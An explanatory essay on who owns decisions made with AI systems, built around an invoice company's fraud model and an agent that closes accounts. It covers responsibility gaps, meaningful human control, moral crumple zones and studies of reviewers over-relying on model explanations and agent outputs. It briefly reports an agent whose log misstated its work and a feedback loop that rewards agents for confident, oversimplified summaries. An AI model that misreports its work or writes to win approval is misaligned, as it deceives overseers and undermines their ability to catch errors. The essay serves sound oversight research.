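Counterfactuals can sometimes provide evidence of discrimination. If a clerk could show that the model would have ranked a man with the same record higher, that alone might be grounds for a review. But companies are unlikely to volunteer such counterfactuals. Advice about the future concerns things people can change, such as their speed, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as sex or age. Changing a clerk's sex or age alone might also make no difference when changing both would. With ten yes-or-no features of this kind, there are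 1,023 combinations to test.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would be enough, by the organisation's own standards, to overturn a decision. They set aside complaints about discrimination and focus on factual error. They argue that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can at best show that the model makes an error somewhere near the case in question.

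Suppose a new supplier at stage B learns that the company would have paid an established supplier's otherwise identical invoice. The new supplier argues that invoices this similar deserve the same treatment. Even if they do, paying the established supplier could be the mistake. Or suppose LIME indicates that a long payment history raises the fraud score when it should lower it. If LIME's linear model fits well enough, the fraud model must be wrong about some similar invoice, but it may still be right about this one.

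Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the company trains ten models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed, and all ten perform about equally well. Seven would hold the payment and three would release it. At the company's chosen threshold, the facts in the supplier's record warrant one decision or the other, so either three or seven of the models must be wrong:

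P(error) ≥ min(share that hold, share that release) = min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

This is the chance that a model picked at random from the ten gets this invoice wrong. It doesn't prove that the company's own model got it wrong, and it assumes the company has no good reason to prefer that model to the others. Still, it gives the supplier a strong case for asking a person to check the invoice.

Incorrect data can be more decisive. Suppose a clerk mistyped the supplier's account number, so the record wrongly shows changed bank details. With the correct number, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.20 and the company would pay. An explanation that mentioned the bank details might have alerted the supplier, but Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records, which is more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people have the model rerun with other inputs.

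The third kind is evidence the model did not use. An honest supplier can look risky on every fact the model uses, so the data may justify the hold even when it is a mistake. For example, the supplier may have just merged with another firm and have a letter from its bank to prove it. The model has no input for such a letter, so a person has to read it and have the authority to release the payment.

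Counsellors who help clients deal with social agencies and challenge decisions had similar priorities in the study *Humans in the Contestability Loop*. They wanted information about the procedure first, along with tools for exploring a model's predictions. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires knowing the rationale as well as the system. For a held payment, that includes the reason for the threshold.

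Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals with the help of a case worker. The limit protects private data and makes the model harder to copy. For fraud detection, the company might prefer to have an employee run the tests for the supplier, so that a fraudster can't use them for practice. Either way, a person has to complete any review that the explanation starts.

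### When the argument holds

For stage A, the argument holds if the clerks decide from the invoice, the contract and their own enquiries. One test is whether the company could still defend a clerk's decision if the score and its explanation were deleted from the file. The company must also have tested the whole process, including the clerks, and must keep sampling the low-scored invoices. A clerk must be able to correct a false alarm before it harms the supplier. These conditions can lapse without any change to the software, for instance if the clerks become too busy to do more than accept the score.

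The staff ranking could meet some of them only if the company stopped keeping it secret. The clerks would have to see their positions and the data behind them, correct mistakes, and add facts the model lacked. A manager would then have to defend any promotion or dismissal without citing the ranking. If the manager could do that, the company might reasonably question whether it needed the ranking.

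## What it takes for a person to own a decision

A manager owns a dismissal if they can defend it without citing the system's staff ranking. To own a decision, a person must have the authority to decide otherwise, know both the case and the system's limits, have enough time to decide and the means to act on their judgment, and answer for the decision afterwards.

If the invoice company applies these conditions to stage C, the agent may no longer close suppliers' accounts by itself. It proposes each closure, and the head of payments decides.

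The head of payments doesn't own the decision if any one of these conditions is missing. If the finance director has ordered the head of payments to accept every proposal that contains no obvious mistake, the finance director has already made the decision, and the head of payments only signs it. A head of payments who has full authority but sees only the agent's summary is also just signing. One who knows the supplier well, but hasn't been told that the agent tends to mistake mergers for fraud, has no reason to doubt a proposal to drop a firm that has just merged. Time matters too, because a file is no use to someone who can't finish reading it.

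Suppose instead that the head of payments has read everything, disagrees with the agent and is entitled to refuse, but has no way to stop the software from closing the account at midnight. The head of payments can then only watch it happen. If the head of payments can also stop the closure, but nobody will ever ask for reasons, they have real power and can close an account out of dislike.

Someone who must answer for the closures but lacks the other conditions is a scapegoat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that responsibility in such cases has fallen on the person closest to the failure rather than the person with control, so the person blamed could not have prevented it. It recommends checking who has control before an incident happens. If the responsible person has too little control, the company can give them more or make them answer for less.

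All five conditions come in degrees, since nobody knows everything about a case. A reasonable minimum is that the person would have decided differently if the file had supported a different decision. The company can test this by slipping in a few closures it knows are unjustified and counting how many the head of payments rejects.

### Cause, liability, oversight and audit

Several other ideas sound like ownership but answer different questions.

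| Idea | Question | For a wrongly closed account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | Whose acts contributed to the outcome? | The clerk who mistyped the account number |
| Liability | Who must pay or face punishment? | The company, perhaps even if nobody was careless |
| Oversight | Who can notice that the running system is going wrong and stop it? | The engineer who watches the number of closures |
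| Audit | What happened, and did it follow the rules? | The auditor who reads the records months later |
| Ownership | Who made the choice, and must justify or change it? | The head of payments |

A company can't make someone subject to every kind of liability just by writing their name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Where those are missing, blaming the named person may be unfair and may fail in court.

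*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system that gives inquiries evidence by recording what agents do and later working out which recorded acts caused a harm. Such an audit record could prove that the head of payments approved a closure in four seconds, but it couldn't give them the time to make a better decision.

A decision owner also differs from a system owner, who answers for how a system is set up, limited and monitored but doesn't decide each case. The system owner at the invoice company chooses the threshold for a hold, the accounts the agent may act on and the tests it must pass after an update. The decision owner should answer a supplier who asks why the company closed its account, while the system owner should answer if ten suppliers ask why the company keeps mistaking mergers for fraud. Either owner can do the job well while the other fails. For example, the head of payments might reject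 bad proposals all year without anyone repairing the agent that makes them.

### Why approving every decision may not be oversight

In the redesigned stage C, the head of payments is a gate, because no account closes without their approval. Baum and Laux argue that being a gate doesn't make someone an overseer. They define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce the risks AI creates. An overseer is therefore a kind of switch, someone who can correct the process from outside, while a gate is part of it. If the head of payments starts approving everything, an overseer should notice, but the head of payments is badly placed to notice it themselves.

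One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that this can lead to conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. If the company has nobody else to monitor the process as it runs, they suggest that someone at another level review the overall pattern of decisions. The software can also show the approver where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

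A switch that stops the system lets a person own a decision only if they can use it before the decision takes effect. An engineer watching the system can stop a closure in time. A reviewer who reads the log on Friday can only change what the system does next week, so the reviewer can't own the closures already in the log. The company could change that without hiring anyone by delaying closures until after the Friday review. A person can also set the agent's limits before it starts, which affects every closure but doesn't decide any particular one.

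Seck distinguishes systems whose outputs people can override from systems that can't carry out certain actions until a person has judged the case. Requiring a person's judgment first can prevent errors that an override could only correct afterward. This is a good reason to require it for an account closure, which the company can't easily undo, provided that the person judging the case meets the five conditions. For a payment hold that the company can release the same afternoon, a well-prepared override may protect suppliers better than a clerk who approves every hold without reading the case.

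### The argument for a human owner

When the company closes a supplier's account, the supplier can reasonably expect somebody to justify the closure, and to reverse it if the justification fails. An explanation of the model's output can't justify the closure, because it shows what influenced the output but not whether those influences were good grounds for acting. A person must be responsible for justifying the closure or reversing it, because nobody can hold a model to account.

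The argument applies only when a wrong decision would do serious harm and the person harmed could have something to say that would change it. A supplier, for example, is not owed a justification for its invoice's place in the clerks' queue.

Language models complicate the point about explanations because they can write justifications as well as lists of influences. If a manager asks the agent to defend closing the account, it may produce excellent reasons. It may produce equally good reasons for reopening the account if asked. The supplier needs someone with authority to adopt one of the two justifications and act on it.

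Whether a model can be accountable depends on what accountability involves. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, says that calling someone responsible commonly means either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise them. An agent can at least produce an explanation on request, but censuring it achieves little, and the company would end up paying any fine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) nevertheless recommends developing ways to hold an AI itself accountable, or an associated entity such as its owner. Its most difficult case is an agent that causes harm, has no identifiable owner and keeps running. The invoice company, by contrast, chose its agent, pays for it and can switch it off, so a sanction on the agent would in effect be a sanction on the company.

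Even if all this is right, a person may not have to own the decision. Perhaps nobody has enough control over it to own it fairly, or the organisation can answer for it as a whole, or the supplier needs only compensation.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks that when a machine keeps learning, nobody has enough control to be responsible for everything it does. A person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator this control by specifying what the machine will do. A manual can't do that for a machine that keeps learning. In one of Matthias's examples, an executive misses an important meeting because an adaptive lift leaves them waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the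 building. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody can justly take responsibility, and calls this the responsibility gap.

An AI system can still save work when an expert checks each output and takes responsibility for it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the AI system saved radiologists a lot of work, although at least one of them still read every mammogram. An agent that gathers the evidence for a closure can save work too, even if the head of payments makes every decision. Matthias rejects expert checking too quickly for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist, arguing that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine.

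Matthias also looks for responsibility in the wrong place, at least for a company's internal systems. The system owner can't predict which honest supplier the model will flag next, but tests can show roughly how often it will flag one, and the owner connected it to payments anyway. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a particular machine will work. That is a fair point about a particular error, but it doesn't excuse the owner's choice to accept the error rate. Matthias even allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. The company can also narrow the gap by not letting the model learn between tests. This only helps so far, because a language-model agent can still behave unexpectedly after reading a new email.

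Philosophers have since divided the gap into four, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. There may be nobody to blame for a harm (a culpability gap), nobody who can explain why it happened (gaps in moral and in public accountability), or nobody in a position to prevent it (a gap in active responsibility). Ownership can close the last three even where the culpability gap remains. For example, a head of payments who closes an honest supplier's account after a careful inquiry may deserve no blame, but must still explain the closure to the supplier and can reverse it.

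*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes fatalists, who think the gap can't be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Between these positions, Baum, Kiener and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability" in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). This is a person's duty to answer for what an agent does, regardless of fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. Two system owners may take identical precautions and, by luck, only one may have to answer to a ruined supplier. But being asked for reasons is a much lighter burden than punishment, so the unfairness is easier to accept.

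### Meaningful human control

Another response to the gap is to design systems that prevent it. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of lethal force but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed one from a theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

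*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if these were different. A system can fail this condition and still give correct answers. One classifier that told wolves from huskies had learned to rely on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The agent at stage C would fail in the same way if it closed accounts because colleagues disliked the suppliers, even if most of those suppliers turned out to be frauds. Running the agent on the same files with and without the colleague's email therefore tests tracking.

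*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or could understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately react to them because of those effects. They need not be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of an accident, but the driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

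One person has to meet both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one half, so there is still a gap in responsibility. The invoice company would have the same gap if the vendor's engineers knew about the trouble with mergers but the head of payments, who signs the closures, did not.

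*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study that applied both conditions in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. The paper suggests interviewing the people who work with software agents and asking, among other things, when they believe human approval is required. The company could ask its clerks this and compare their answers with the agent's actual settings.

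Meaningful human control demands less than ownership in some ways. It doesn't require the system's purposes to be good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war is in control of it, and culpable for that reason. It also doesn't require a person to decide each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can exercise control from further away, although some critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator must decide shortly before every attack. A good system owner could therefore satisfy both conditions without hearing of the supplier whose account the agent closed.

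### The moral crumple zone

A company can also fill a gap in responsibility by blaming the nearest human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technological system instead of a person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on incorrect information, and managers had chosen not to shut the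 reactor down over a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, was a similar case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. As the angle grew more extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The pilots had the authority and the controls to fly the plane, but little understanding of what was happening and almost no time. American news coverage concentrated on their mistakes. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

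Elish argues that this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the way the system is set up steers blame towards the operator. Certification rules, for example, count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, the failure is counted as the pilot's. Not every automated system steers blame this way. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while its display showed that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, fault had already been assigned to the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

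In the invoice company, the crumple zone would be a clerk who approves holds at a pace someone else set. When an honest supplier goes bankrupt, the company records in an internal report that the clerk approved the hold, then sends the clerk on a training course. This is unfair to the clerk, and it leaves the threshold unchanged, so the next supplier is no safer.

### Whether the organisation can answer instead

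Flight 447 has since become an example of organisations answering for a failure. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding acts of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). The companies have said they will appeal.

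The verdict supports the view that an organisation can answer for a failure without any individual doing so. Holding the organisation responsible may be most accurate when a failure results from many people's choices about sensors, training and displays, and it keeps the blame off the pilots. But the verdict took 17 years, and the court could fine each company only the maximum of €225,000.

Even if a company accepts full liability for closing a supplier's account, someone still has to open the file, hear the supplier's side and reopen the account. If the company can only reply that "the company decided", and nobody inside can defend the decision or change it, the supplier can sue but gets no justification. The organisation can therefore bear the liability, but it needs people to give reasons and change the decision. A small panel could own the decision instead of one individual if it had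 the authority, knowledge, time and means, and if its members couldn't escape questions by passing them to each other.

### Whether compensation would be enough

Matthias notes that when no particular person is at fault for an accident, society already shares the cost through taxes and insurance. The invoice company could similarly pay interest and a fixed sum to every supplier whose invoice it wrongly held, without asking who was to blame. This is a good idea for most holds at stage B, because the supplier needs money quickly and the payments give the company a reason to reduce its errors.

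Even if the company paid compensation without assigning blame, someone would still have to examine the invoice, establish that the particular hold was wrong, and have the authority to admit the mistake. Compensation also works less well the less financial the harm is. Paying a supplier doesn't restore the jobs of workers it laid off after losing its account, or clarify whether the company still suspects it of fraud.

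Air France paid the families of Flight 447's victims €17,500 per victim in 2009, but the legal battle continued. After a court found Airbus and Air France guilty of manslaughter, Daniele Lamy, the president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said, "Justice has absolutely been done" (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The 2009 payment was small, so the case can't show that no sum would have been enough. But the fine was tiny for companies of that size, and it's hard to believe that the relatives were waiting for the money.

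### Setting an agent's rules in advance

If an agent takes hundreds of small steps a day, having a person approve each one removes most of the agent's benefit, while an occasional look at the totals comes too late for many harms. Baum and colleagues propose adding oversight before the agent acts. A person writes down the rules, constraints and values the agent must follow, and the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a human. After the agent acts, the person inspects the logs and revises the rules.

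A manager can leave much of this unsaid with a human employee, who has absorbed the organisation's habits and can answer when asked whether they see why it matters. An agent can't be relied on to do either. It may respond correctly to every immediate reason, such as changed bank details, and still work against the company's wider aim of keeping honest suppliers. Baum and colleagues therefore want those wider reasons written in a form that the agent can follow and a person can check.

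Their scheme also helps assign responsibility when something goes wrong, by separating failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends closing the account of a merged firm. The system owner may have forgotten to write a rule about mergers. The rule may have been written but left out of the agent's instructions, or the agent may have received the rule but not followed it. Or the same mistake may have appeared in last month's logs, which nobody read.

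This describes a system owner's job in detail and gives that person something definite to answer for, but it doesn't make them the owner of every decision the agent makes. Someone who wrote a sensible rule about mergers in January has not considered the supplier whose account might be closed in June. The rules should make the agent stop before closing an account and pass the file to the head of payments, with enough time left to read it.

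## How well people with explanations catch a model's errors

A head of payments who has time to read the whole file can still approve a closure that the file doesn't support. Companies attach explanations to a model's output partly to help reviewers notice when the model is wrong, and many experiments have tested whether this works.

### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, people judge cases whose answers the researchers already know. Some people decide alone, some also see the model's output, and some see both the output and an explanation. If the explanation helps, people who see it should decide better than people who see only the output.

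A single accuracy figure can hide how often people catch the model's errors, which is what a company most needs to know. Suppose clerks make yes-or-no decisions on 100 invoices, and the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Output only | Output and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs the clerks accept (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs the clerks accept (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 81 |

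The explanation raises the clerks' accuracy from 78% to 81%, but they catch 5 of the model's errors instead of 10. If the missed errors are large frauds, the company is worse off. Careful studies therefore score people separately on cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. In the table, the explanation cuts under-reliance from 12 cases to 4 and raises over-reliance from 10 to 15. Both changes would also occur if the explanation merely made the clerks more inclined to agree with the advice.

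Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. A clerk with this bias might trust the score even with the supplier's letter about its new bank on the desk. Anchoring is another cause. People agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. But it is sensible for a clerk with no other evidence to follow a model that is usually right, even though the clerk will then accept some wrong outputs.

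### Early experiments

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when a model's answers came with explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the model alone did better than the people it was helping, whether or not they saw explanations. In one study, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores.

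Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. When the researchers also highlighted the words behind the model's answer, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could easily be chance.

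So little changed because, on the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved performance by about 5% on the cases the model got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and participants saw after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have learned to discount the model.

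### What the pooled results show

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds and reads new papers on generative AI. The system's October 2026 run pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) studies the narrower question of how much an explanation adds when people already have the AI's advice.

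All three use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

| Comparison | Source | g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with AI, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
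| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice without one | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together often do worse than the stronger of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team ran the same experiment with different images and texts. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also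 good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Haag's result of 0.09 is very small. In the beer-review experiment, it would have amounted to about half a percentage point of accuracy. The result falls to 0.05 and is no longer statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and rises to 0.28 in those with the highest. It was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. Haag measured overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers caught more of the AI's errors.

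Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but they call this finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too. People may also have gained by following a strong AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this effect when it tested advice from an AI that drew on several kinds of data. The share of trials in which people followed right advice or overruled wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when they saw a separate verdict for each kind of data together with explanations. But people had become more willing to follow the AI, and no better at telling its good advice from its bad. Across the experiment, they overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and it had been right in about two-thirds of those.

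An average across many tasks can hide the ones where explanations do help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive.

### Reviewing a language model's answers

A language model's fluent explanations can be more persuasive than a bar chart of attributions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 participants, who earned a bonus for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right.

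| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That describes one-sided arguments better than traces. In their results, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. People shown arguments for both sides were least likely to accept wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could be chance. Bansal and colleagues had tried something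 similar, highlighting the words for and against the model's answer, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. Palod's participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in reasoning traces and asked 50 people to find them. Participants preferred traces that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step traces. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms. A company that asks its clerks which explanations they like could therefore choose ones that make errors harder to find.

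### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent may finish a long task before anyone looks at it, and the result may look complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to produce six short programs with a coding agent. Two of the programs had errors that the automatic checks caught, two had errors that the checks missed, and two were correct. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct program.

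Participants readily noticed the errors that made the checks fail, but resolved only 28 of the 71 hidden ones. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is sound. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose hidden errors they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went to making the repairs.

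Skill and feedback seemed to matter more. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%. After the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had actually performed, the rate rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may account for part of that. Seeing a program visibly fail also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but most of an agent's work is correct, so a reviewer would usually have become less alert before the next hidden error.

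A better display may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, but the basket held only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The head of payments could make the same mistake with a closure file that describes a careful investigation of the wrong supplier.

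### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Work by Fok and Weld, and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, helps explain why the results vary so much. Lim and colleagues summarise it as showing that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. A highlighted sentence in a contract is a good explanation by this standard, because the reader can see at once whether it supports the answer. A clerk who sees an attribution of 0.40 for "changed bank details" still has to find out what changed, so that explanation is a poor one.

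The invoice company could replace that number with the old and new account numbers, the date of the change and the telephone number it already had for the supplier. The clerk could then check the concern with one call. An earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this approach. It compared three ways of summarising an agent's work, and people found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. A reviewer can check the result against the requirements, while the flowchart mainly shows how much work the agent did.

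### Asking the reviewer to decide first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Explanations and confidence scores help people understand the AI, while other designs, often called cognitive forcing, make people weigh the evidence themselves. The simplest of these designs requires reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's, which protects them from anchoring and shows how often the two disagree.

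In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced over-reliance. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users may like them less. The designs can also reduce reliance too far. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance on a language model without improving appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more of its good advice.

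Separate judgments help because people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may repeat its error instead of offsetting it.

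Deciding first is hard to arrange. At stage A, an invoice's place in the queue reveals its score before the clerk opens it. At stage C, the head of payments knows from a file's arrival that the agent wants to close the account. To avoid this, the company would have to place some invoices at random in the queue and send the head of payments some files on accounts that the agent would keep. It would also have to include evidence that the agent didn't select. This takes staff time, so the company might have people decide first only for closures and large payments.

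### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking long use of automated systems to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and lost expertise. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their programming skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

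Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then favours agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is easier to measure than whether the approved action was right.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise a long series of actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because reviewers need judgment to use these tools and are losing it. They doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has yet shown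 that they will, and training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse.

The experiment with the coding agent gives only limited support to either side. People who often delegated work to agents were no better or worse at resolving hidden errors than people who rarely did, which counts against both easy adaptation and rapid decline. But with 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The improvement after feedback suggests that people can learn to review agents if someone tells them what they missed, though such feedback is rare when nobody knows about the error.

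The decline may be slower than Mitchell and colleagues fear, but a company can guard against it by having reviewers regularly do the work without AI. The invoice company already needs clerks to inspect a random sample of low-scored invoices. If it hides the scores from them, the clerks also get to practice working without AI and are reminded what ordinary invoices look like.

### Planted errors as a test of attention

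The company can test its clerks' attention the same way it can test the head of payments' judgment, by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries. The company might add an invoice with a forged account number to the queue, give it a low score and a reassuring explanation, and see whether the clerk stops it. The software must block the payment even if the clerk approves it.

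The test needs many planted errors to estimate a clerk's catch rate precisely. If a clerk catches 8 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%. A company with few reviews may have to pool several clerks' results, which can show how well the process works but not much about any one clerk.

The planted errors must also resemble the ones the company fears. If they are as obvious as a failed software check, nearly everyone will catch them, and the company won't learn whether people catch hidden errors. The company should also count false alarms, since a clerk who rejects every invoice catches every planted error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well people intervene and recover after spotting a problem, as well as the time and mental effort it takes. A clerk may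 spot a forged number but not know how to stop the payment.

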